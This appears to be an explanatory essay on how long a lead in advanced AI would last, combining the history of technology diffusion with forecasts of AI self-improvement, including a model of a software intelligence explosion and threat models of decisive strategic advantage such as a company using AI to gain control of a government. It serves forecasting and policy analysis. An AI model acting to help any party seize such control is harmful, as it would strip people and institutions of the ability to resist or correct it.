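# How long would an advantage in advanced AI last? The speed of self-improvement and the spread of the technology

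## What does it mean to say that an advantage in AI would be short?

Forecasters and economists disagree about how long the first developer of highly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would stay ahead. Some expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, in which rivals invest and imitate until the early lead disappears, and doubt only how quickly this would happen. Others think AI may be different because a good enough AI could take over the work of building better AI, and the first developer to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, observes that the two camps often rely on competing intuitions and lack a shared way to distinguish a temporary lead from a lasting one.

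The question is hard partly because people use "advantage", "lead" and "asymmetry" for several different quantities. In a 2014 exchange of letters, two people talk past each other for roughly this reason.

### The argument from mobile phones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, forecasts a "singularity" around 2045, when technical progress becomes too fast for unaided human minds to follow. In June 2014 Joseph Ting, an adjunct associate professor at Queensland University of Technology, wrote to ask him whether an elite might dominate it. Ting thought that if technologies that lengthen life or sharpen body and mind were for sale, people who could not pay for them risked being "outdone, outlived, if not exploited" by people who could. The letters appeared on Kurzweil's website as *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014).

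Kurzweil argued that falling prices erode the advantage the rich have in a new technology. He wrote that all information technology gets about 50% cheaper each year. For this reason, he said, there were now about six billion mobile phones, about a billion of them smartphones, when only the wealthy could afford one fifteen years earlier. He added that the rich get a new technology when it is expensive and does not work very well, and that by the time it works perfectly it is almost free.

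Phone prices can't have halved every year for the fifteen years to 2014, because a $1,000 phone would then have ended up selling for about three cents. The price of a fixed amount of computing can fall that fast, but manufacturers put much of the saving into making phones better, and people with money kept buying the better ones.

Ting made a similar argument in reply. He accepted that phones had spread across the world, including to poor regions, but asked Kurzweil to compare the latest iPhone with a Nokia that cannot connect to the internet. He added that in poor countries even a good phone may depend on a slow network with patchy coverage. He wrote that the best and cheap versions of an enhancement would both improve, but a wide gap would remain between them because people compete for prestige and sellers charge what the rich will pay. Kurzweil's own numbers imply that only about one phone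 in six was a smartphone, which supports Ting's point.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others had raised the same worry with Kurzweil nine years earlier. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described four stages in the life of an information technology. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a little better and is merely expensive, then it works quite well and is inexpensive, and finally it works extremely well and is almost free. He wrote that moving from the first stage to the last took about a decade, and would take five years by about 2015 and two to three years by about 2025. He extrapolated these figures from the assumption that the general rate of technical change doubles every ten years, whereas economists who study adoption lags measure them country by country.

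His main example does not fit the rule very well, because phones took closer to two decades than one. By his own account, a portable phone marked a film character as rich or powerful in the mid-1990s, and in 2005 phones were still between the third and fourth stages. The figure of six billion in his letter came almost a decade after that.

The letters were about enhancing human beings. Kurzweil applied the argument to AI itself in *AI will democratize our future*, a piece for Axios, in December 2017. He predicted that computing power that cost $1 million then would cost $100 by 2035, and that nearly everyone on earth would carry a device able to run AI. That price would fall by roughly 40% a year, slightly slower than the rate in his letter. He was still comparing AI with phones in a Guardian interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, covered in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary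 says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. David Honigmann, who reviewed the book for *The Spectator*, thought its optimism failed at this point and called Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". The objection has some force, because falling prices do not determine what the owners of a technology will do with it.

### Lag, capability, access and power

In its simplest sense, an advantage in AI is a lag, the number of months or years between the leader reaching a given capability and a follower reaching it. The leader is usually the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence, or the public frontier, which counts only the systems that developers have released. The follower is often the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a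 model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests of the field.

A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. It differs from the lag, which is a length of time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo admits that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in clock time. (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.) Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a motorway.

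Suppose the second car is three seconds behind while both are doing 10 metres a second, so 30 metres separate them. Later both are doing 30 metres a second and the second car is two seconds behind. The distance between them has doubled to 60 metres, even though the delay has fallen by a third. Kokotajlo also gives a reason why the delay might shrink, which is that if most progress comes from discoveries open to everybody, it acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally.

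Kurzweil's forecast of shrinking lags is about how far behind the followers are in time, while Ting's example of the iPhone and Nokia is about how far behind they are in capability. Converting one measure to the other requires knowing how fast the technology is improving.

Ting's example also involves a gap in access between users, which can exist even where there is only one developer. Two people may use the same company's AI on the same day and get very different service, because one pays for the strongest model and plenty of compute (the computing power needed to train, test and run AI systems) while the other uses a free version on an old phone. Falling prices help the second person but don't necessarily narrow the gap. By Kurzweil's figures from 2017, $100 in 2035 would buy as much computing as $1 million bought in 2017. But $1 million in 2035 would then buy what would have cost $10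 billion in 2017, so a person spending $1 million would still get ten thousand times as much computing as a person spending $100.

Whether that ratio matters depends on what people want the technology for. Kurzweil cites AIDS drugs, which improved while their price in poor countries fell from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about one hundred. A patient who takes the cheap drug loses nothing when a richer patient takes a better one. The same is true of free information on the Web, another of his examples. Ting was thinking of rivalry, where an improvement in my position is worth little if my opponent's has improved more. AI will have uses of both kinds. A person can ask it about a rash, or can face someone else's AI in a lawsuit or a financial trade. Low prices remove most of the worry about uses like the first, but little of the worry about rivalry.

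A power asymmetry is a state in which some people or countries can do with AI what others cannot match or resist. It need not grow in step with capability. Even an enormous lead in chess would give no country military power. A modest lead in the right area can be overwhelming, as Kokotajlo (2019) tries to show from naval history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He writes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he means roughly that one new ship could defeat an entire old fleet. He says that he is no historian, and the claim is surely too neat, but it illustrates how a ten-year lag might separate a navy that can fight from one that cannot.

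A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Kokotajlo stresses that it is an ability, and that its holder may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail. Sytsma likewise separates the economic capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. Predicting that a country will hold such an advantage is therefore a weaker claim than predicting that it will rule the world, and an argument that nobody would want to rule the world does not count against the first prediction.

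### Who is competing with whom?

The phone comparison also merges two contests. In one, developers or states compete to build and use the best AI. The other is between the people who own and control the most capable AI and everyone else, including the owners' customers, employees and fellow citizens.

Sytsma models competition between a leading and a following state or group of states. He tracks how good each side's AI is, how widely its economy uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it on. These can change separately, so a follower might copy the leader's best model within months and still lack the data centres to use it across its economy. The lag in model quality would then understate how far behind the follower is. In some scenarios, the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, and the follower falls further behind even though knowledge keeps leaking to it.

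Kurzweil and Ting were arguing about the gap between owners, or at least the rich, and everyone else. The spread of phones is weak evidence even about that gap. Six billion phones gave a great many people a useful device but no say over the firms that designed the chips and ran the networks. This hardly seemed to matter, because a phone company cannot use its phones to do its customers' work or to overpower a government. If AI can do most of the work that people now do, the difference between using a system and controlling it becomes much more important.

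The two contests can easily have different outcomes. Two countries' best AI systems might never be more than a month apart, while in each country a single company or ministry decides who may use the strongest ones. Neither country would have much of an advantage over the other, but most people in both would have no means of resisting those who run the systems. Or one company might be far ahead of all its rivals and sell its AI to the whole world at a very low price. Access would then be nearly equal, but the company could withdraw it.

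Open-weight models bear on both situations, since a rival state and a private citizen can download the same file. The developer cannot take the file back, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the risks of such releases because a dangerous model would stay in circulation too. It also protects anyone who fears dependence on a supplier. But the file does not include compute, and a country with a million advanced chips can do far more with it than someone with a laptop.

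The contests can also overlap. Kokotajlo says in his review that he imagines a company with a decisive advantage gaining control of the United States government, not going to war with it. The company would do this through lobbying and activism that its technology had made more effective. It would need a lead over the institutions of its own country, and the size of its lead over foreign rivals might hardly matter at first.

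### Short by what measure?

AI also differs from phones in that it could design its own successors. Much of the debate is about what happens after human-equivalence, the point at which AI systems can do the work of skilled human researchers, including AI research. Self-improvement could then begin in earnest, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do more of that research. Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to have access to its own design and to improve itself "in an increasingly rapid redesign cycle".

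This fits poorly with Kurzweil's reassurance about lags. In *The Singularity Is Near* he supposes that machine intelligence will at least double in capability each year once people have begun to merge with it. At exactly one doubling a year, someone two years behind has a quarter of the leader's capability, and someone ten years behind has about a thousandth. Shorter lags therefore do narrow the gap, as he hopes, if the pace holds steady, but if the redesign cycle keeps getting faster, a two-year lag contains more and more doublings and the gap grows.

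In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo roughly estimated how short a decisive lead could be. He started from a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the last three centuries, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Thirty years of progress would take three years at 10 times the speed and under four months at 100 times, so a lead of that length might be enough. When he later found the mistake about clock time, he withdrew his argument that a leader could easily keep such a lead while everyone accelerated, but he stood by this conversion.

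He acknowledges that the conversion is an argument by analogy. It assumes that whatever a conqueror needs will speed up along with research, but some of it may not. If factories and weapons still take years to build, a four-month lead in research could run out before they were ready.

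## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they did two hundred years ago. But for most of that period, even as the delay shrank, the gap in how much rich and poor countries used new technologies grew. Economists took about fifty years to separate the delay in arrival from the gap in use, because they began with a method that counts adopters but not how much each one uses a technology.

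### Counting adopters, then measuring use

The method comes from a study of American farming. Hybrid corn seed, which breeders make by crossing genetically unlike plants, yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed, yet farmers in some states took it up a decade before farmers in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to the share of each area's corn land that farmers planted with hybrids. The share rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, so the graph looks like a stretched S. Its formula is that of the logistic curve:

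Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Y(t) is the share at time t, and K is the ceiling at which growth stops. The slope b sets the speed, and a moves the curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its ceiling when t = −a/b.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960, *Science*) explains that when the adoption curve has a slope of 1, adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88%, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight. Griliches dated the arrival of hybrids in an area from the year when farmers planted 10% of the corn land with them. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Profit explained much of the difference. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed, and farmers switched fastest where the extra bushels were worth most. In western Nebraska and similar areas, the ceiling on adoption was only about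 30 to 60%, because hybrids were not profitable on the worse land.

Counting adopters works well for hybrid corn, which a field either has or does not, but badly for electricity, because a country with one power station counts the same as a country with a thousand. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) instead measures how many years earlier the United States last used a technology as heavily per person as a given country does. The paper argues that the number of computers and mobile phones in a country matters, as well as their presence. It was replying to the economist David Weil, who thought that poor countries could not be very far behind in technology because producers in India already had both. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as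 the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. In 1970, the countries more than fifty years behind in electricity did not generate enough to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each inhabitant.

The same three economists assembled data on about 115 technologies for *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), and found that the S-curve no longer fits once the measure includes how much each adopter uses. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, therefore fitted a different curve, which Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, developed further. In simplified form it is:

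log of use = A + Bt + C ln(t − T − D)

T is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the time between the invention and the technology's arrival in a country. A is the intensity of use, or how much a country uses the technology once it has it, adjusted for income. B and C describe how use grows over time. The logarithm climbs steeply just after arrival and then flattens, so the economists can date the arrival from the bend in a country's curve even if nobody recorded it. Suppose that two countries of equal income have the same number of telephones today. If the number is still rising fast in one and has nearly flattened in the other, the economists infer that telephones came later to the first country, which uses them more intensively.

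Comin and Hobijn put the average adoption lag at 45 years, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri later studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the lags of poor countries had moved closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. On average, non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the measured lags and intensities into a model of growth, these differences produced about 75% of the increase in the income gap. The figure depends on the model, and poverty is surely also a reason why countries use less technology. Still, a study of arrival dates alone would have missed most of the twentieth century's divergence.

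### Two centuries of adoption lags

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, February 2026), a working paper from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), gives the longest run of estimates. It applies Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to the older data. The average adoption lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the results, with intensities converted from logarithms.

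| Technology | Year of invention used | Mean adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 110 |
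| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

On average, developing economies used a technology 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A separate regression in the same paper gives 44%, so the evidence supports only a rough figure of about half. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.2% shorter in developing economies and 0.7% shorter in advanced ones. The gap in intensity widened for technologies invented before 1990 and narrowed for those invented since, which Fink and colleagues take as a sign that digital technology may help poor countries catch up.

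That last finding rests on weak data. The only technologies in the study from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, and for these the study counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. When it counts cellphones themselves, intensity is 43%, about the same as for electricity. The 135% for 4G comes from a model that adjusts for income and date of arrival, so it does not mean that poor countries have a third more people on 4G.

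The very short lags also call for caution. Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of their 2,233 estimates, or 57%, and discarded the others as implausible or statistically imprecise. For 2G they kept only 23 of 110. They accepted estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. That tolerance hardly matters for spindles, but it is five times the average lag for 4G. The 4G data cover just 54 countries and stop in 2023, so no measured lag could exceed 14 years.

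Part of the fall from 117 years to 2 comes from comparing an entire new industry with an upgrade to an existing one. A country that got its first railway had to build nearly everything, whereas a company that installs 4G usually has masts, customers and a billing system from 3G. Cellphones (14 years) and the internet (6 years) are fairer comparisons with the telephone (51 years), and they still show a large fall.

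The lags also depend on somewhat arbitrary invention dates. Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years largely because Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype.

### The mobile phone, from 1978 to 2026

The first commercial mobile phone services opened in 1978, according to the World Bank's *Statistical Appendix* (2012). The table shows mobile subscriptions per 100 people since 1990. The high-income figures for 2001 and 2011 come from the same appendix. The rest come from the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in World* and its companion series for high-income countries and the least developed countries, a United Nations category of several dozen very poor states.

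| Year | World | High-income countries | Least developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 1999 | 8 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 2001 | – | 50 | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 84 | 118 | 42 |
| 2015 | 96 | 123 | 67 |
| 2024 | 112 | 139 | 84 |

High-income countries took eleven years to go from about 1 mobile subscription per 100 people to 50. The least developed countries took about as long, passing 1 in 2002 and 50 between 2012 and 2013. In Griliches's terms, the slopes of the two curves were nearly the same, but the second curve began some twelve years later. Developing countries as a whole were closer behind. They reached 70 subscriptions per 100 people at the end of 2010, six years after developed countries, according to TV Technology's *Mobile Subscriptions Outnumber Toilets*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital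 technologies, calculated that developing countries were 9.4 years behind Sweden in mobile phones in 2008 and 72 years behind it in infant mortality in 2007 (ITU 2009).

The lag was steady, but the gap in subscriptions between high-income and least developed countries widened and then narrowed. It grew from about 50 per 100 people in 2001 to 76 in 2011, even though the poorest countries were by then adding subscriptions very fast, and it was still 55 in 2025.

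The popular claim that mobile phones went from a luxury to worldwide use in twenty years is right if you count from the early 1990s. The world had 1 subscription per 100 people in 1994, 84 in 2011 and 101 in 2017, so it took 17 years to reach something like general use and 23 to reach one subscription per person. Kurzweil, who dated the luxury phone to the mid-1990s, started from about the same point. Counting from the first commercial service in 1978, it took 29 years to reach 50 subscriptions per 100 people and 33 to reach 84. The twenty-year figure leaves out the roughly fifteen years when phones were on sale but almost nobody had one.

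The number of mobile subscriptions is an imperfect measure of how many people use mobile phones. Many users have several SIM cards, and the World Bank reported that 28% of subscriptions in the United Arab Emirates in 2010 were duplicates. Cash machines and laptops can have subscriptions too. Subscription counts can also understate access where people share phones. Senegal had 57 subscriptions per 100 people in 2009, but 87% of its households had a mobile phone, because the average household had nine members.

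Surveys of ownership avoid most of these problems. In 2025, 82% of people aged ten or over owned a mobile phone, and 53% did in low-income countries, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025). The newest ITU figures are 84% worldwide and 57% in low-income countries, as Wang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. So 48 years after the first mobile phone service, more than four in ten people aged ten or over in low-income countries don't own a mobile phone.

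What people can do with a phone is even more unequal. Wang reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. 5G, the fastest widely available type of network, covers 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. By the time the poorest countries had mostly adopted the phone of the 1990s, the rich countries had moved on to another product. These figures support the point Ting made with his example of the iPhone and the Nokia.

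### Why the lags fell

Around 2000 there were about 700 million mobile subscriptions, 70% of them in high-income countries. Mobile phones later spread to poorer customers, although many analysts had believed that below a certain price no company could make money from them. Fixed telephones had seemed to prove those analysts right, since after more than a century many developing countries had less than one line per 100 people. The World Bank credits the spread of mobile phones to cheaper handsets and network equipment, rising incomes, and competition among companies that had run out of rich customers. Prepaid cards also helped, because people could buy a little calling time when they had the money.

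The same appendix contains good evidence that low prices were not enough and that any one obstacle could hold a country back. In Bangladesh a call cost about one US cent a minute and networks covered 99% of the population, yet only about 64% of households had a mobile phone in 2010. One operator blamed an $11.60 tax on each new SIM card. In Malawi, where two companies dominated the market, networks reached more than 90% of people, but owning and using a phone for a year cost more than half of average income. Angola had fairly low charges but poor coverage.

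Mobile phones also let poor countries skip fixed lines, which economists call leapfrogging. Fixed telephones need a wire to every home and took 128 years to reach a billion users. Mobile phones took just over two decades, since one mast can serve everybody nearby. Later digital products could spread even more easily because the networks and handsets were already in place, and WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes the recent record speeds to this existing infrastructure.

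In the working version of their study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that lags fell throughout the two centuries in their data, starting long before computers or the globalisation that followed the Second World War, so digital networks cannot be the whole explanation.

Differences between technologies account for more of the variation in lags than differences between countries do. Fink and colleagues found that technology explains 58% of the variation and country explains 28%. These shares overlap, and together the two explain 72%. Comin and Hobijn had earlier attributed 54% to technology and 18% to country. Technology's share is bound to be large in a sample that runs from spindles to 4G, because the spread of technologies generally sped up over those two centuries. Among technologies of the same decade, country might matter more. Countries can also cut their lags sharply during periods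 of rapid growth, as Japan did from the later nineteenth century and some East Asian economies did after 1950.

### Technologies that did not design their successors

The record of earlier technologies gives good reason to expect that a useful AI service will reach most countries within a few years, because it can spread over existing networks. It also gives reason to expect that use will stay unequal for much longer, partly because 2 billion people are still offline (ITU, 2026).

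The lags above are a much poorer guide to how long the makers of a technology stay ahead, which is what matters in a contest between AI developers or between states. None of them measures how long the first producer kept its rivals from making the same thing. A country counts as having 4G, for example, whether its companies build the equipment or buy all of it abroad.

None of these technologies automated its own improvement. Hybrid corn comes closest in one respect. Griliches called it the invention of "a new method of innovating", because breeders had to apply it afresh to produce a good strain for each locality. But people still had to do that work, and good hybrids did not reach the South until the mid-1940s, partly because research stations there had produced so few.

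The models behind the measured lags assume that the frontier advances steadily. In Comin and Mestieri's version, the newest form of each technology improves at a constant rate, so a lag of a given length always lowers a country's productivity by the same proportion. At 2% a year, the rate Comin and colleagues say is needed to sustain the growth of American labour productivity over 120 years, a country 41 years behind has technology a little less than half as productive as the best. If the productivity of the best technology instead doubled every year, the pace Kurzweil supposed for machine intelligence, a lag as short as the one for 4G would reduce a follower's productivity by a larger proportion than the average lag of the last two centuries did.

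## How fast could AI improve itself after matching human researchers?

Kurzweil's doubling every year was only a supposition. Other forecasts of how fast AI would improve itself run from days to decades, and nearly all of them build on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because designing machines is one of those activities. The machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

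Good's argument doesn't show how long this would take. If each new machine were 10% better at research than the last, and the next improvement were 20% harder to find, machines would still go on designing better machines, as Good expected, but each would take longer than the one before. An intelligence explosion requires research ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by length. A slow transition lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A parliament could pass laws during a slow transition, but a fast one might be over before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it. Most recent forecasts fall in the moderate class, which includes both two-month and nine-year transitions.

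### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development, and each has a built-in delay.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to develop AI. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although developers can fine-tune an existing model much faster.

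In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they need many months to print enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues guess that matching the existing stock would take about a year, because NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has been doubling roughly every twelve months.

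In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The extra chips then train better AI, which designs better robots. A new factory takes years to build.

AI is expected to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. Chip design should come later, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production should come last because it requires advanced robots. The software feedback loop, which has the shortest delay, would therefore also start first. That is why most forecasts of a sudden change concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates sharply without any more chips.

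The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating once they are running. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. The last figure is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and improvements in their design add to this growth. These odds are judgements informed by data on past research, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. They imply that if a software explosion stalled, progress might speed up again years later, when new chips and factories arrived.

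### A model of the software loop

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden try to estimate how fast the software loop would run. Their estimate begins at the point when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is some way past matching human researchers, because it multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They hold compute constant from then on and assume that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

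Leaving out constants that only set the units, the model consists of three equations:

rate of change of S = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

S is the level of AI software, and R is the total research input, which combines cognitive labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, C. Labour grows in step with software because the researchers are themselves AI systems, and better software lets the company run more of them. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute, which the authors set at 0.5. The exponent λ, set at 0.6, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, set at 0.25, accounts for each improvement being harder to find than the last.

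Since C does not change, progress speeds up only if λα, which is 0.3, is larger than β. Each time software doubles, the company has twice as much AI labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which slows research by 16%. Progress therefore gets about 3.5% faster with each doubling.

The ratio of λα to β is r, the returns to software R&D. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research input doubles. Here it equals 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Writing p for λα gives the rule for how each doubling time follows from the last:

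next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. The size of p determines how quickly the doubling time changes.

With r fixed at 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With the median inputs, software would become infinitely efficient after about eleven months. To avoid this, the model caps software efficiency. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the cap and progress stops.

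### The first six doublings

Applying the rule requires a starting speed. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. It also assumes that effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) has grown about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. The two doubling times are close, but they measure different things, because effective compute includes growth in compute as well as software.

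The authors assume that half of the growth in effective compute comes from software. Software alone would then multiply effective compute by about 3.2 a year, doubling it roughly every seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and the authors shorten this to six to allow for improvements that developers make after training. They then count each doubling twice. They measure software by the number of AI researchers a company can run in parallel, and a company that doubles its training efficiency can also train a smarter model, which they judge to be worth about two doublings in that number. By this measure, software doubles every three months. The six-month figure doesn't exactly fit the initial assumption, because with an equal contribution from compute it would give sixteenfold growth a year rather than about tenfold,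 but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter much.

A year of AI progress at the recent pace is equivalent to eight software doublings. Four came from software itself, and additional compute contributed the equivalent of another four. With compute held constant after AI matches human researchers, the same amount of progress requires all eight doublings to come from software.

The paper's median guess is that full automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast, cutting the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. Its median guess for the ceiling is eleven years of progress away, or 88 software doublings. For r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, times as long as the first, which is 11.0 days. The value of r then falls by 1.2/88 to 1.186, and the calculation repeats.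 For r = 0.8, the exponent is +0.075, and the second doubling takes 12.0 days.

| Doubling | Days, if r starts at 1.2 | Total days | Days, if r starts at 0.8 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 11 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 22 | 12.0 | 23 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 33 | 12.7 | 36 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 43 | 13.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 54 | 14.3 | 64 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 63 | 15.3 | 79 |

Whether r starts at 1.2 or 0.8, software becomes 64 times better after six doublings, and the two cases reach that point only sixteen days apart. But after a full year, software has doubled about 35 times if r starts at 1.2 (more than four years of progress at the recent pace) and about 17 times if r starts at 0.8 (about two years).

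Even when r starts at 1.2, progress speeds up by only a third before it begins to slow. The slowdown starts about five months in, when r falls below 1 after fifteen doublings, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Most of the first year's progress comes from the eightfold jump at the start. If the jump were only twofold, software would double about 9 times in the year instead of 35. So the size of the initial jump matters at least as much as whether r is above or below 1, although r gets most of the attention.

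### Where the inputs come from

The evidence for the size of the initial jump is weak. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with such an automated workforce. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software is half of all progress, this implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28 times. The model's equations give 15 times. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

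The estimate of r starts from better data. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. The authors then adjust this figure five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training.
- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
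- They lower it to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware has brought its own easy improvements, and hardware would now stay the same.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI research is fully automated.

The adjustments matter as much as the data. Without the first adjustment alone, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. The authors allow for such errors with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, hence their estimate of a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

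The authors estimate the ceiling on efficiency gains by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations, by one estimate, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28. Matching human learning would then improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or between two and six allowing for error. They also list ways to do better than the brain. A brain sees very little data for its size, for example, and correcting this might improve efficiency by 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might improve it by 3 to 300 times. The whole list adds between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but the authors consider 14 extremely high and suspect some double counting, so they reduce it to 10. Adding the two parts puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency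 of training that first automated researcher.

### Three years of progress in one

Running the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would fit that much progress into four months. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year was about 20%.

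AI progressed from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT in roughly three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in roughly another three. A jump of that size would matter much more if it began with systems that already matched experts in AI research. The authors think that making thirty years of progress in one year would require either a major change in how AI works or a further 30 orders of magnitude of gains, which they consider improbable.

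They also tried two variations. In the first, training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up, which barely changes the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32%, mainly because they assumed a higher r and a more distant ceiling to reflect the earlier start.

Forethought describes the model as "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warns against trusting the exact numbers. The model treats AI software as a single quantity and does not represent how AI would improve it. It assumes that more effective compute will keep making AI more capable at the historical rate, although companies may have to spend a lot of compute on generating training data. It also leaves out the possibility that a new kind of AI emerges, or that the present kind runs out of improvements soon after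 automation. The model holds compute constant, which makes its forecast too slow if companies keep buying chips.

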